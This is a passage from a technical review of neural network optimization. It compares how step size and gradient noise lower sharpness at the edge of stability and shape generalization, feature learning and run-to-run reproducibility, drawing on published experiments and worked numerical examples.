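Liao and colleagues report that batch sharpness also clustered near 2/η in their runs, but the agreement is loose. With batches of 100, they measured a batch sharpness of about 183 when the full-batch sharpness was about 200. They also defined batch sharpness differently from Andreyev and Beneventano, dividing by ‖g_B‖² before averaging. Andreyev and Beneventano's definition gives more weight to batches with large gradients. For example, if two batches have squared gradient lengths of 1 and 9 and curvatures of 10 and 30, their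 definition gives 28, while that of Liao and colleagues gives 20.

### Two disagreements about the gap

Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law relating the gap to the batch size. This seems to contradict the fitted slope of −1.27, but they measured the gap from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch plateau, which can lie above 2/η. In the fully connected network of Liao and colleagues, the sharpness with batches of 1,000 was 207.4, which is 0.4 below the full-batch value but 7.4 above 2/η. Measured from 2/η, this gap is negative and cannot appear on a logarithmic plot. The formula also assumes weak noise, so it may not hold for very small batches.

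The other disagreement is about what kind of noise produces the gap. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD in batches of 16 with three noisy versions of full-batch descent. One version gave the training examples random Gaussian weights at each step, and its sharpness levelled off below 2/η, as in SGD. The other two added Gaussian noise directly to the gradient, one with equal noise in every direction and the other with the variance SGD gives each parameter. Neither reproduced the lower plateau.

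Random weights change the Hessian from one step to the next, as random batches do, but noise added to the gradient does not. Andreyev and Beneventano conclude that this variation is essential and that matching the covariance of the gradient noise is not enough. The two-variable system has no such variation, yet it predicts a gap for any noise along the sharpest direction.

The experiments may contradict the formula less directly than they appear to. Noise that matches only each parameter's variance lacks the correlations between parameters, so it can be much weaker along a particular direction. For example, if the noise in 1,000 parameters always moved together, its variance along their common direction would be 1,000 times that of independent noise with the same variance per parameter. A decisive test would match the variance along the sharpest direction while holding the Hessian fixed.

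### Dividing the reduction in sharpness

To divide the total reduction between step size and noise, one can train the same network in three ways. Gradient flow gives the sharpness S₀ without either effect, full-batch descent gives S₁ with finite steps, and SGD at the same step size gives S₂ with both. The step size then accounts for S₀ − S₁ of the reduction and noise for S₁ − S₂, so the share of the step size is

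(S₀ − S₁)/(S₀ − S₂)

Liao and colleagues measure sharpness under full-batch descent (S₁) and SGD (S₂). I assume a value of 400 for S₀. In the fully connected network, the step size then lowers the sharpness by 192.2 and noise lowers it by another 17, so the step size accounts for 92% of the total reduction. In the convolutional network, the reductions are 198 and 71, and the step size accounts for 74%.

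Other measurements suggest that S₀ for the fully connected network plausibly lies between about 400 and 600. The network's full-batch sharpness followed 2/η at step sizes down to 0.005, where the threshold is 400, so without a limit it would reach at least roughly 400. In the earlier run by Cohen and colleagues with a threshold of 600, the sharpness of a network of the same design stayed below 600. Setting S₀ to 600 would raise the share attributed to the step size from 92% to 96%.

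There is no comparable range for the convolutional network, and its share depends heavily on the assumed baseline. The share falls from 85% with a baseline of 600 to 40% with a baseline of 250.

For the VGG with batch normalization that Cohen and colleagues trained, the measured baseline sharpness was about 178 times the threshold of 12.5. Even if noise then removed all of the remaining sharpness, the step size would account for more than 99% of the reduction. This share is high mainly because the network would have sharpened so much without a limit, so it does not show that noise has little effect at a sharpness of 12.5.

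The shares also depend on the training settings. In the fully connected network with an assumed baseline of 400:

- With η = 0.01, batches of 1,000 instead of 50 raise the share of the step size from 92% to 99.8%, because little noise remains.
- With η = 0.02 and batches of 200, the threshold is 100 and the share is about 99%.
- With η = 0.005 and batches of 200, the threshold equals the baseline. The step size then accounts for almost nothing, and noise accounts for nearly all of a small reduction.

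The order of comparison matters because the two effects interact. The calculation above introduces finite steps first and noise second, but one could instead start with SGD at a small step size and then raise the step size. If small-step SGD took the convolutional network to a sharpness of 300, for example, noise would account for 100 of the total reduction of 269, and the step size's share would be 63% instead of 74%. With vanishing steps, SGD follows gradient flow, so the step size would account for the entire reduction.

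When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the step size partway through a run, the full-batch sharpness rose but settled below its level in a run that had used the smaller step from the start. A fair comparison of settings therefore needs separate runs from the same initialization.

The choice of scale also affects the result. With a baseline of 400, comparing logarithms instead of differences reduces the two shares from 92% and 74% to 88% and 61%.

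These percentages measure contributions to the reduction in sharpness, not how much each factor affects which solution a run reaches. Many solutions have the same sharpness, and noise may affect which of them a run reaches without changing the sharpness. Noise could also move a run from the earlier minimum B to minimum A, which would lower the trace but raise the sharpness from 10 to 18. Its contribution to the reduction in sharpness would then be negative, although it had changed the solution completely. In sparse regression, large steps had opposite effects on the solution with and without noise.

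### Test accuracy at equal numbers of steps

Test accuracy is hard to compare across batch sizes because training usually runs for a fixed number of passes through the data, so large batches get fewer steps and may be undertrained. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed this problem by giving every batch size 9,765 steps. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum and, at each batch size, searched for the learning rate with the best test accuracy.

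| Batch size | Best test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

As the batch size rose from 2,048 to 32,768, accuracy on new images fell by five percentage points, even though the final training loss also fell. Smith and colleagues saw a similar drop without batch normalization, on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, and on two other tasks with different architectures. They conclude that gradient noise can improve generalization.

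Accuracy rose as the batch grew from 256 to 2,048, so more noise was not always better. However, the number of passes through the data also rose, from about 50 to 400. The largest batch tested contained about two thirds of the 50,000 training images, so even that run had some noise.

In this experiment, the learning rate was tuned for each batch size. After adjustment for momentum, the best value was 8 with batches of 2,048 and 32 with the two largest batches, though the best value for the largest batch was very uncertain. Large-batch training was still less accurate, so larger steps did not make up for the missing noise in this setup.

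Smith and colleagues also compared batch sizes over a fixed 200 passes through the data. For batches up to about 512, the best test accuracy of plain SGD did not depend on the batch size b, and the best step size η was proportional to b. Doubling both b and η halves the stability threshold 2/η but leaves the ratio η/b unchanged. Accuracy thus tracked this ratio, which sets the amount of noise, and did not change with the threshold.

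In another experiment, Smith and colleagues kept the batch size at 64 and raised the training budget from 50 to 6,400 passes through the data. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. They take this as evidence for an optimal level of noise early in training. But with the batch size fixed, a larger learning rate both increases the noise and lowers the sharpness threshold 2/η, so either could explain the better test accuracy.

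### Raising the noise at a fixed step size

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, increased the noise without changing the batch size or the nominal step size. At each step they drew two independent batches and combined their gradients, g₁ and g₂, into

a·g₁ + (1 − a)·g₂

The weights in the combination ag₁ + (1 − a)g₂ of two batch gradients add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. The combination multiplies the variance of the noise by a² + (1 − a)². With a = 2, it is 2g₁ − g₂ and has five times the variance of a single batch gradient.

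For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached its best accuracy, 88.05%, with batches of 100. With a = 2, the best accuracy was 88.77%, with batches of 300. The extra noise also helped large batches, and with a = 10, batches of 5,000 reached 88.26%, slightly above the best result of ordinary training. The standard deviations over ten runs were about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, so the gain at a = 2 is small and the gain with batches of 5,000 may be due to chance.

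Mori and Ueda used Adam, which makes their results harder to interpret because extra noise makes the gradients larger and so shortens Adam's steps. Repeating the experiment with plain SGD would separate the effects of noise and step size more cleanly.

### Matching SGD with full-batch training

Geiping and colleagues asked whether full-batch training could reach the accuracy of SGD if they tuned it specifically for full batches. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed the training procedure in stages:

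| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, settings designed for SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the initial gap came from optimization. The first full-batch run had only 300 steps, one for each pass through the data. Clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.25, then raised accuracy by more than six points. It acts like a smaller learning rate when the gradient is large, so these runs are not gradient descent with a constant step size. With clipping, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's, but its accuracy on new images was still almost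 two points lower.

The explicit penalty closed most of the remaining gap. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks of 128 images, or 32 in the final version, and added to the loss

(η/4) × the average of ‖g_B‖² over the blocks

where g_B is the gradient on block B. This is the mini-batch counterpart of the gradient-norm penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived for full-batch descent, and it comes from a similar small-step approximation of SGD. The average can be split into two parts:

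average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖∇L‖² + average of ‖g_B − ∇L‖²

The last term is the variance of the gradient noise that SGD would have with these blocks. For example, if two blocks have gradients of 3 and −1 for one parameter, the full gradient is 1. The average squared gradient is 5, of which 1 comes from the full gradient and 4 from the disagreement between the blocks. The penalty therefore favors parameters at which the blocks' gradients agree, even though training draws no random batches.

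Geiping and colleagues showed that training can match the accuracy of SGD on this task without random sampling, but they replaced the sampling with a penalty that imitates one of its effects. The step size alone was not enough. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, from 93.85% to 93.75%. With the penalty on blocks of 32 images, doubling the rate raised accuracy from 94.97% to 95.68%.

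Adding the same penalty to SGD changed its accuracy by 0.11 points, to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs, as expected if SGD already has much the same bias. The full-batch method also matched or slightly exceeded SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet (another convolutional design), and came within about half a point of it on a VGG.

The results of Smith and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues are compatible. In the equal-step comparison by Smith and colleagues, large-batch training had no penalty to replace the lost gradient noise, and accuracy dropped. Geiping and colleagues added such a penalty, and full-batch training recovered the accuracy of SGD.

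### Removing the remaining randomness

The full-batch runs in the table still used random crops and flips of the training images. Geiping and colleagues repeated the training without augmentation to remove this last deliberate source of noise. The modified full-batch method reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after they retuned its learning rate.

A further experiment used a fixed dataset containing ten augmented versions of each training image, created in advance. A single full-batch run with clipping and the penalty reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without clipping and the penalty, full-batch accuracy was 88.44%. The extra images thus provided the benefit of augmentation without fresh random changes at every step.

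Fresh randomness adds little even to SGD's accuracy in this setting. With the same batches in the same order on every pass, accuracy was 95.25% instead of 95.70%. Geiping and colleagues trace this small difference to batch normalization. With a normalization method that does not depend on the batch, the results were 94.44% and 94.55%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Nothing in a fixed sequence of small batches is random after the initial choice, but each step still differs from the full-batch gradient. The benefit of small batches in these runs therefore came mostly from computing each step on part of the data, and very little from choosing that part at random.

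## Experiments on which examples and features benefit

The experiments so far compared whole networks by sharpness, loss or accuracy. These averages can hide opposite effects on different training examples. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, looked for such effects by splitting full-batch runs in two when the sharpness first reached 2/η.

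### One run with two continuations

Kwag and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error. Every run began with η = 0.01, for which the sharpness threshold is 200. When the sharpness reached 200, they split the run into two branches. One kept the same step size and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved it to 0.005, which raised the threshold to 400, so training in that branch was stable until the sharpness reached 400.

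The two branches had the same initialization, data and history, and neither had gradient noise. Kwag and colleagues compared them at equal total training time, because smaller steps cover less distance. They reported medians over five seeds.

They followed four groups of 50 images, with 25 from each class. The class center is the average image of a class.

| Group | How they chose or made the images | Branch that fitted the group faster |
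|---|---|---|
| Typical | Close to the class center | Smaller step |
| Boundary | The 50 nearest neighbors split almost evenly between cars and trucks | Smaller step |
| Atypical | Typical images pushed away from the other class, by three times the difference between the two centers | Edge of stability |
| Mislabelled | Typical images with the label switched | Edge of stability |

Fitting a group faster is not always an advantage, since for the mislabelled images it means memorizing wrong labels sooner. The results also concern the order of learning more than its outcome. When the two branches split well after the sharpness had levelled off, they reached similar solutions and the differences between groups were smaller.

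### Why a gain for one group slows the others

At the edge of stability, oscillation adds the sharpness-lowering term −(α/β)∇S to ordinary descent. Let ℓₖ be the average loss on group k, and let Δₖ be this loss in the smaller-step branch minus the loss in the branch at the edge. Kwag and colleagues show that for a short time τ after the split,

Δₖ ≈ (α/β)(∇ℓₖ · ∇S)τ

A positive Δₖ means the group does better at the edge. This happens when moving towards lower sharpness also reduces the group's own loss.

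Not every group can gain, because Δ averaged over the whole dataset is negative during progressive sharpening. The average of ∇ℓ over all training examples is ∇L, and ∇L · ∇S equals −α, which is negative in this phase. If one group gains, the rest of the data must therefore lose more in total. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' proof that the loss never falls faster along the central flow than under gradient flow.

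For example, suppose the data consists of two equal groups, A and B, with loss gradients (1, 1) and (−3, 1), and ∇S is (1, 0). The average gradient is (−1, 1), so ordinary descent moves in the direction (1, −1). This leaves the loss on A unchanged and lowers the loss on B at a rate of 4. At the edge of stability, the motion along ∇S disappears and the direction becomes (0, −1), which lowers both losses at a rate of 1. The loss on A now falls, the loss on B falls more slowly than before, and the average rate drops from 2 to 1.

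Kwag and colleagues mostly measured how well each group's gradient lined up with the sharpest direction, u, instead of ∇S. They used the squared cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This value rose to nearly 1 for the atypical images as the run approached the edge, but stayed below 0.2 for the boundary images. In the branch at the edge, it then fell for the atypical images as the network fitted them, and the sharpest direction turned towards the boundary images. In the other branch, it stayed high for the atypical images until the sharpness reached 400.

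Alignment with u is only a stand-in for the quantity in the formula, because ∇S was nearly perpendicular to u (median squared cosine 0.05). Kwag and colleagues therefore also computed ∇S directly for three seeds. The two measures gave the same leading group at 77% of checkpoints, compared with 25% for a random choice.

### Two conditions for a gain

Kwag and colleagues argue that a group benefits only if its gradient lines up with the sharpest direction and does not fade during training. They tested each condition with a separate control.

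To remove the alignment, they pushed each atypical image as far as before, but in its own random direction, perpendicular to the difference between the class centers. The median distance from the class center hardly changed (70.3 instead of 69.4), but alignment collapsed and the gain largely disappeared. Atypical images therefore gain only if they are atypical in a similar way, because gradients that share a direction add up, whereas random ones mostly cancel. For a group of 50 with independent random gradients, the squared component of the average gradient along u is about one fiftieth as large as for a single example.

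Kwag and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy to make the gradients fade. The slope of this loss with respect to the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to the given label. The value of 1 − p is 0.01 for an image fitted with p = 0.99, but 0.9 for a mislabelled image with p = 0.1. The gradient of the atypical group still pointed along the sharpest direction, but its squared component there shrank by orders of magnitude. The mislabelled images became the only group that gained. This control is less clean than the one for alignment because the loss function also affects the curvature and the path leading up to the split.

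The atypical images are artificial, and their pixel values can fall outside the valid range. Kwag and colleagues therefore measured the alignment of each of the 10,000 unmodified training images with the sharpest direction. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class center and this alignment was −0.11 while the sharpness was still rising, 0.39 at the edge of stability, and negative again later in training. Naturally unusual images tend to line up with the sharpest direction for part of the run, but the correlation is moderate and does not show that the network fits them faster.

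### Other networks and more classes

Which groups gained depended on the network. In a small convolutional network, both the atypical and the mislabelled images gained, while in a ResNet without batch normalization, the mislabelled images gained most. Distance between raw pixels matters less in these networks because their early layers transform the image. In the fully connected network, the atypical images still gained most under SGD with batches of 128, so moderate gradient noise did not remove the effect.

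The pattern weakened with more classes. Kwag and colleagues repeated the full-batch experiment on ImageNet32, a set of photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, with three seeds for each number of classes. With two or three classes, training at the edge of stability helped only the atypical images, and the smaller step was better for every other group, including the mislabelled images. With five or ten classes, the smaller step was better for all four groups.

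Kwag and colleagues suggest that several sharp directions compete with one another in tasks with more classes, and that the network has already fitted the atypical images by the time it reaches the edge of stability. In the car and truck experiment, the largest eigenvalue at the split was 200.3 and the next largest was 99.7, so one direction dominated. The evidence that particular groups of examples benefit is therefore strongest for tasks with two or three classes.

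### Features that pull in opposite directions

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every training image. At a given step, they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them into groups by eye, rather than defining the groups in advance.

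These images came in pairs of groups that shared a strong feature, but the network had to respond to it in opposite ways to classify both groups correctly. In one pair, the shared feature was a bright blue sky, and one group contained planes while the other contained objects from other classes. One step raised the predicted probability of "plane" for every image with a sky, and the next step lowered it, so the losses on the two groups swung in opposite directions. Rosenfeld and Risteski call such features "opposing signals." They also found them in text, where a colon is sometimes followed by a new line and sometimes by the word "the."

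Their theoretical model suggests why such features produce high curvature. In a version with one weight per feature, the loss is, up to a constant,

L = ½(cb − B)² + ½sc²b₀²

Here b is the weight on a useful feature, b₀ is the weight on the opposing feature, and c is an output weight that multiplies both. B is the correct value of cb, and s is the strength of the opposing feature. The best value of b₀ is zero, because the opposing feature pulls equally in both directions.

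The curvature along b₀ is sc², so it rises as the network learns the useful feature and c grows, even while b₀ stays near zero. With s = 10 and η = 0.02, the threshold is 100, and b₀ becomes unstable once c exceeds about 3.16. When b₀ starts to oscillate, the gradient with respect to c gains the term sb₀²c, which pushes c down. A larger step size therefore limits c to a smaller value, and the network has to fit the useful feature with a larger b. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that the sharpness rises in a version with many features, but they show the later oscillation only in simulations.

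They also compared step sizes without gradient noise. They trained a VGG with batch normalization at η = 0.1 and again at a much smaller step size, which the paper gives as both 0.005 and 0.0005. They then fed each network plain blocks of color, such as sky blue, and measured the length of the resulting internal feature vector. The lengths matched in the two runs until the large-step run became unstable. After that, the length slowly declined in the large-step run but kept growing in the small-step run.

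Since both runs used exact gradients, the difference must come from the step size. The control measures how strongly a network responds to a color, not whether it misclassifies a bird against a blue sky. The experiment does not directly test Rosenfeld and Risteski's suggestion that large steps reduce reliance on simple features that generalize poorly. In a separate run using SGD with a batch size of 128, the paired losses still moved in opposite directions, but less regularly.

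### A feature that small steps do not learn

In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) give a more exact example with full-batch gradient descent. Each input is a list of d = 200 numbers, all with Gaussian noise of variance 1. One randomly chosen entry also contains a signal of +3 or −3, and the sign of the signal is the label.

The network applies ReLU(xᵢ + b) and ReLU(−xᵢ + b) to each entry xᵢ, then sums the results with weight a⁺ for the first kind of unit and a⁻ for the second. All units share the bias b. With b = 0, much of the noise passes through. With b = −2, only entries with absolute value above 2 contribute, so most of the noise disappears while a signal of 3 still contributes 1. Ahn and colleagues call such units "threshold neurons."

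The network was trained on 300 examples with logistic loss, with the bias b starting at 0. At step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025, the bias barely moved. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss fell unevenly and the sharpness was at the edge of stability. When total training time was equal, test accuracy rose with the step size, so covering less distance does not explain the lower accuracy of the small-step runs.

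The step size at which this change occurs follows from the stability calculation. Early in training, a simplified model with two variables approximates the network. One is A = d(a⁻ + a⁺) and the other is the bias b. The loss depends only on the product A·g(b), where g(b) is the average of ReLU(z + b) over a standard normal variable z. Near A = 0, the curvature along A is g(b)²/4, and A moves with an effective step size of 2d²η. It is therefore stable if

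2d²η · g(b)²/4 < 2, or η < 4/(d²g(b)²)

At b = 0, g(b)² is 1/(2π), which gives a step-size limit of 8π/d², or about 0.00063 for d = 200. With a larger step, A swings back and forth across zero. Lowering g(b) reduces the loss on both sides of the swing, so the bias falls until A is stable again. At η = 0.0025, stability requires g(b) to be at most 0.2, which means a bias of about −0.5 or lower.

Ahn and colleagues prove that in this model the final bias is of order 1/d² when η is below the limit by a fixed margin, and clearly negative when η is above it by a fixed margin. They also observed biases falling while the loss moved unevenly in a ResNet-18, a network the proof does not cover, trained with full-batch gradients on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

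The negative bias helps here because the signal is in a single large entry. If the signal were spread thinly over all 200 entries, the same bias would discard much of it.

### Sparse features and misleading cues under SGD

Other evidence on features comes from training with gradient noise. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) report that SGD with large steps bounces between the sides of a valley, which keeps the loss roughly constant. The longer this phase lasts, the sparser the features the network learns. They attribute this to the gradient and the noise together, so their result does not show what large steps would do without noise. In the sparse regression experiments by Even and colleagues, noise reversed the effect of large steps.

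Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested which of two cues a network uses. Their training images contain an intended cue, such as the shape of a digit, and an easier misleading one, such as its color. The intended cue always predicts the training label. The misleading cue matches the label in 97.5% of the training images in two of the datasets below and in 90% in MNIST-CIFAR, but it is uninformative at test time. They trained most networks with batches of 100 until the networks classified every training image correctly, and raised the learning rate until training diverged or accuracy dropped sharply.

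| Dataset | Intended cue | Misleading cue | Network | Test accuracy across learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Digit color | Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Digit color | ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 object | Digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% |

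Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but Barsbey and colleagues report no full-batch run, so the gain could come from larger steps, more noise or both. Their other comparisons suggest that noise may matter as much as step size. In further runs with a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, test accuracy varied between 72.3% and 92.2% across learning rates, and between 68.4% and 90.3% across batch sizes apparently ranging from 3 to 100.

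The proposed mechanism does not need random batches. The network first learns the easy cue, so it misclassifies the few images in which the cue does not match the label. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confident in these wrong predictions. These few images then dominate the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of the images are exceptions, and the network's output favors the class indicated by the cue by a margin k. The loss is log(1 + eᵏ) on each exception and log(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on every other image. The exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. Their share of the gradient with respect to k rises less, from 7% to 79%, but above k ≈ 3.7 they outweigh all the other images and push the network away from the cue.

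Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated closely with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from the exceptions during training. This supports the mechanism but does not establish it, because the learning rate could affect both quantities separately.

### When two cues predict the same label

The exceptions in these datasets have correct labels, so giving them more weight teaches the network the intended cue. The mislabelled images in the experiment by Kwag and colleagues also kept large gradients under cross-entropy, but there the extra weight made the network memorize errors sooner. Gradient descent cannot distinguish correctly labelled exceptions from mislabelled examples, so whether emphasizing them helps depends on the dataset.

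If both cues predict every training label, there are no exceptions, so the mechanism proposed by Barsbey and colleagues cannot favor either cue. The step size can still affect the choice through the curvature. In the earlier model with the single input (1, 2), small steps put all the weight on the larger number and large steps shifted it to the smaller one, provided that training found the smallest norm allowed by the stability limit. This calculation is the same whatever the numbers represent. If the larger number represents the background of a picture and the smaller one the object, larger steps move the network towards the object, and if the two are swapped, larger steps move it towards the background.

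Kwag and colleagues observed a similar reversal in a real network when they repeated their experiment with cats and dogs, where the boundary images were further from their class centers than the atypical ones. This time the boundary images lined up with the sharpest direction and gained at the edge of stability. The branch at the edge was also more accurate on 50 boundary test images that an attack had altered slightly to cause errors.

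Kwag and colleagues then pushed the atypical images further out, by ten times the difference between the class centers instead of three. This time the atypical images gained, and the smaller-step branch was more accurate on the attacked boundary images. The network, loss function and step sizes were unchanged, so the change in the data reversed the effect. The accuracy results come from a single seed, and Kwag and colleagues call them preliminary.

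The effect of step size could be tested directly by training on Colored MNIST with full batches and comparing several step sizes at equal total training time. Repeating the experiment with color as the intended cue and shape as the misleading one would show whether large steps favor the intended cue or just the cue that is harder to learn.

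## Repeated runs: whether a selector without noise makes the same choice

Even if large steps favored one of two cues on average, different runs could still learn different cues. Without gradient noise, runs from the same starting point give the same result. But each seed sets a different starting point, so a selector would make the same choice on every seed only if it led those different starting points to the same solution.

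### What full-batch training makes repeatable

In exact arithmetic, shuffling the data does not change a full-batch run, because an average does not depend on the order of addition. One exception is batch normalization computed over groups of examples, because shuffling changes the groups and therefore the loss.

Computers round every intermediate result, which makes the order of addition matter. Single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Adding 100 million, then 1, then −100 million gives 0, but adding the 1 last gives 1. Summers and Dinneen measured a 0.003% difference in the output of one operation in cuDNN, a GPU library for neural networks. No seed controls this variation, so one can only switch it off, which slowed their training by about 15%.

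All of this concerns repeated runs from the same starting point. Whether runs from different starting points reach the same solution depends on the shape of the set of minima.

### The same rule from different starts

In the xy model, the minima with x and y both positive form a single curve, whose flattest point is (1, 1). A method with a lasting drift towards lower sharpness, such as label-noise SGD or normalized gradient descent, brings every run that reaches this curve close to (1, 1). Full-batch gradient descent with small steps ends at different points depending on where it starts. With η = 0.01, a run from (3, 0.1) ends with a sharpness of 9.21, and a run from (2, 0.1) ends with 4.46. Label-noise SGD is therefore more consistent here than small-step gradient descent, despite its noise. In a larger network, sharpness might have several local minima along the manifold, and runs with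 a lasting drift could then stop at different ones.

Larger steps shrink the set of stable minima. In the xy model, the sharpness of a stable minimum can lie anywhere between 2 and 200 at η = 0.01, but only between 2 and 5 at η = 0.4. Progressive sharpening also raises the lower end of the range by pushing sharpness up towards 2/η. Repeated runs of a real network may therefore end with nearly the same sharpness, but this is weak evidence that they found the same solution, because the set of minima with a given sharpness still has millions of dimensions.

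When two minima are equally flat, a preference for flatness does not determine which one gradient descent reaches. The choice does not matter if the minima differ only by a swap of the two factors in the xy model, or of two hidden units in a network, because the predictions stay the same. But when two cues are equally useful, symmetric minima can give opposite predictions.

Take a model that predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the cues. It has two training examples, (1, 1) with target 1 and (−1, −1) with target −1. Every pair of weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1 fits both examples, and all these fits have a sharpness of 4. With r = 1 − w₁² − w₂², each step of gradient descent replaces

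wᵢ by (1 + 2ηr)wᵢ

for both weights. Because both weights change by the same factor, their ratio never changes. A run from (0.3, 0.1) ends with 90% of its output coming from the first cue, and a run from (0.1, 0.3) ends with 10%. On the input (1, −1), where the cues conflict, the first run predicts 0.8 and the second predicts −0.8.

In this model, the initialization alone determines which cue dominates, with or without noise. Changing the step size has no effect on this as long as the runs converge. Training on one example at a time has no effect either, because both examples give the same update. Label noise makes r fluctuate, but each update still multiplies both weights by the same factor. Real images partly break the symmetry, and curvature or noise may then favor one cue.

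### Predictable averages and unpredictable swings

Damian and colleagues describe gradient descent at the edge of stability as "far from being chaotic," referring to the feedback that controls the sharpness, which they analyzed for a single unstable eigenvalue. Cohen and colleagues, a group that includes Damian, later described the individual swings in the same dynamics as "highly sensitive to initial conditions" when one eigenvalue is unstable and "often chaotic" when several are.

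The two-variable system of displacement and excess sharpness shows how both descriptions can be right. A run that crosses the threshold with a smaller displacement has a longer cycle and a larger overshoot. With α = β = 1, reducing the displacement from 0.5 to 0.000001 raises the peak sharpness in the continuous approximation from 1.10 to 5.23 above the threshold. When the displacement at the crossing is tiny, rounding errors can change it by a large factor. Two otherwise identical runs can then soon reach different points in their cycles and have different sharpness at the same step.

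But both runs have the same averages over a full cycle. Since dX/dt = XY, the logarithm of the displacement X changes at the rate Y. X returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the excess sharpness Y must average zero. Y also returns to its starting value, and it changes at the rate α − βX²/2, so X² must average 2α/β. These averages don't depend on the size of the loop. The cubic term lowers the sharpness in proportion to X², so its average effect is the same in both runs, and their centers follow nearly the same path.

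When several directions are unstable, the swings affect one another. With three, the curvature takes six numbers to describe, and swings along any direction can change all six. The motion no longer has to repeat in closed loops. In the earlier comparisons, the central flow still predicted the average size of the swings with three unstable directions.

Those comparisons started gradient descent and the central flow from the same parameters. They show that the central flow can predict gradient descent's average path from a given start, but they don't show that runs from different starts end in the same place. The central flow is deterministic, but it can reach different minima from different initializations.

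The averaging argument above assumes that α and β change little during one cycle. If the averaging fails, a small difference could still change the endpoint for a given initialization. If a valley splits in two, the branch a run enters may depend on where it is in its swing when it reaches the split. A swing can also be large enough to throw the parameters out of the valley, which becomes more likely as the step size grows.

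### Step sizes close to divergence

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, calculated exactly how large a step the xy model tolerates. From almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a minimum if η is below

η* = min{1, 8/(s + √(s² + 16(1 − xy)))}, where s = x² + y²

and it fails to converge if η is above this value. Applying the formula to the three earlier runs at η = 0.4 helps explain why they behaved so differently:

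| Start | Critical step size η* | 0.4 as a share of η* | Result at η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.3, 0.44) | 0.731 | 55% | Same branch, x still larger, sharpness 4.50 |
| (3, 0.1) | 0.430 | 93% | Same branch, y now larger, sharpness 3.27 |
| (3, 0.2) | 0.434 | 92% | Other branch, sharpness 2.41 |

As shown earlier, the branch or the order of the factors can flip only when ηr, the step size times the residual, leaves the range from −1 to 1. In the run from (2.3, 0.44), ηr stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Gan's convergence proof for losses of the form l(xy) covers only step sizes small enough to prevent such flips. At those step sizes, the factor that starts larger stays larger, so the starting point determines which of the mirrored minima the run reaches.

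Near the critical step size, the results are far more sensitive to the starting point than they appear in the table. For a fixed step size, gradient descent converges from some starting points and diverges from others. Liang and Montúfar prove that any region touching the boundary between these two sets, however small, contains starting points that lead to very different minima. A starting point picked at random from such a region can lead to a final sharpness anywhere from the lowest possible value to 2/η, which at η = 0.4 means anywhere from 2 to 5. Specifying the starting point more precisely does not narrow the prediction unless it excludes the boundary.

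They trace this to how a step transforms the parameter space. Around the boundary, one step stretches a region and folds it so that it covers itself three times. This moves nearby points apart and brings distant points close together. Roughly speaking, the number of distinguishable paths at least triples with every step.

Weight decay can make it harder to predict which minimum the xy model reaches. Adding (λ/2)(x² + y²) to the loss leaves only two minima, at x = y = ±√(1 − λ), which have the same sharpness and give the same output. For λ = 0.2 and almost any start very close to (3, 0.1), the theorems guarantee convergence when η is below about 0.41. They also guarantee that the run reaches the nearer minimum when η is below about 0.21. Between these values, the run may reach either one.

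Close to the boundary of convergence, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can change which minimum gradient descent selects. Without weight decay, this boundary is a smooth ellipse, apart from exceptional starting points with zero probability. Adding weight decay makes it a fractal, with fine structure at every scale, so even whether a run converges becomes hard to predict.

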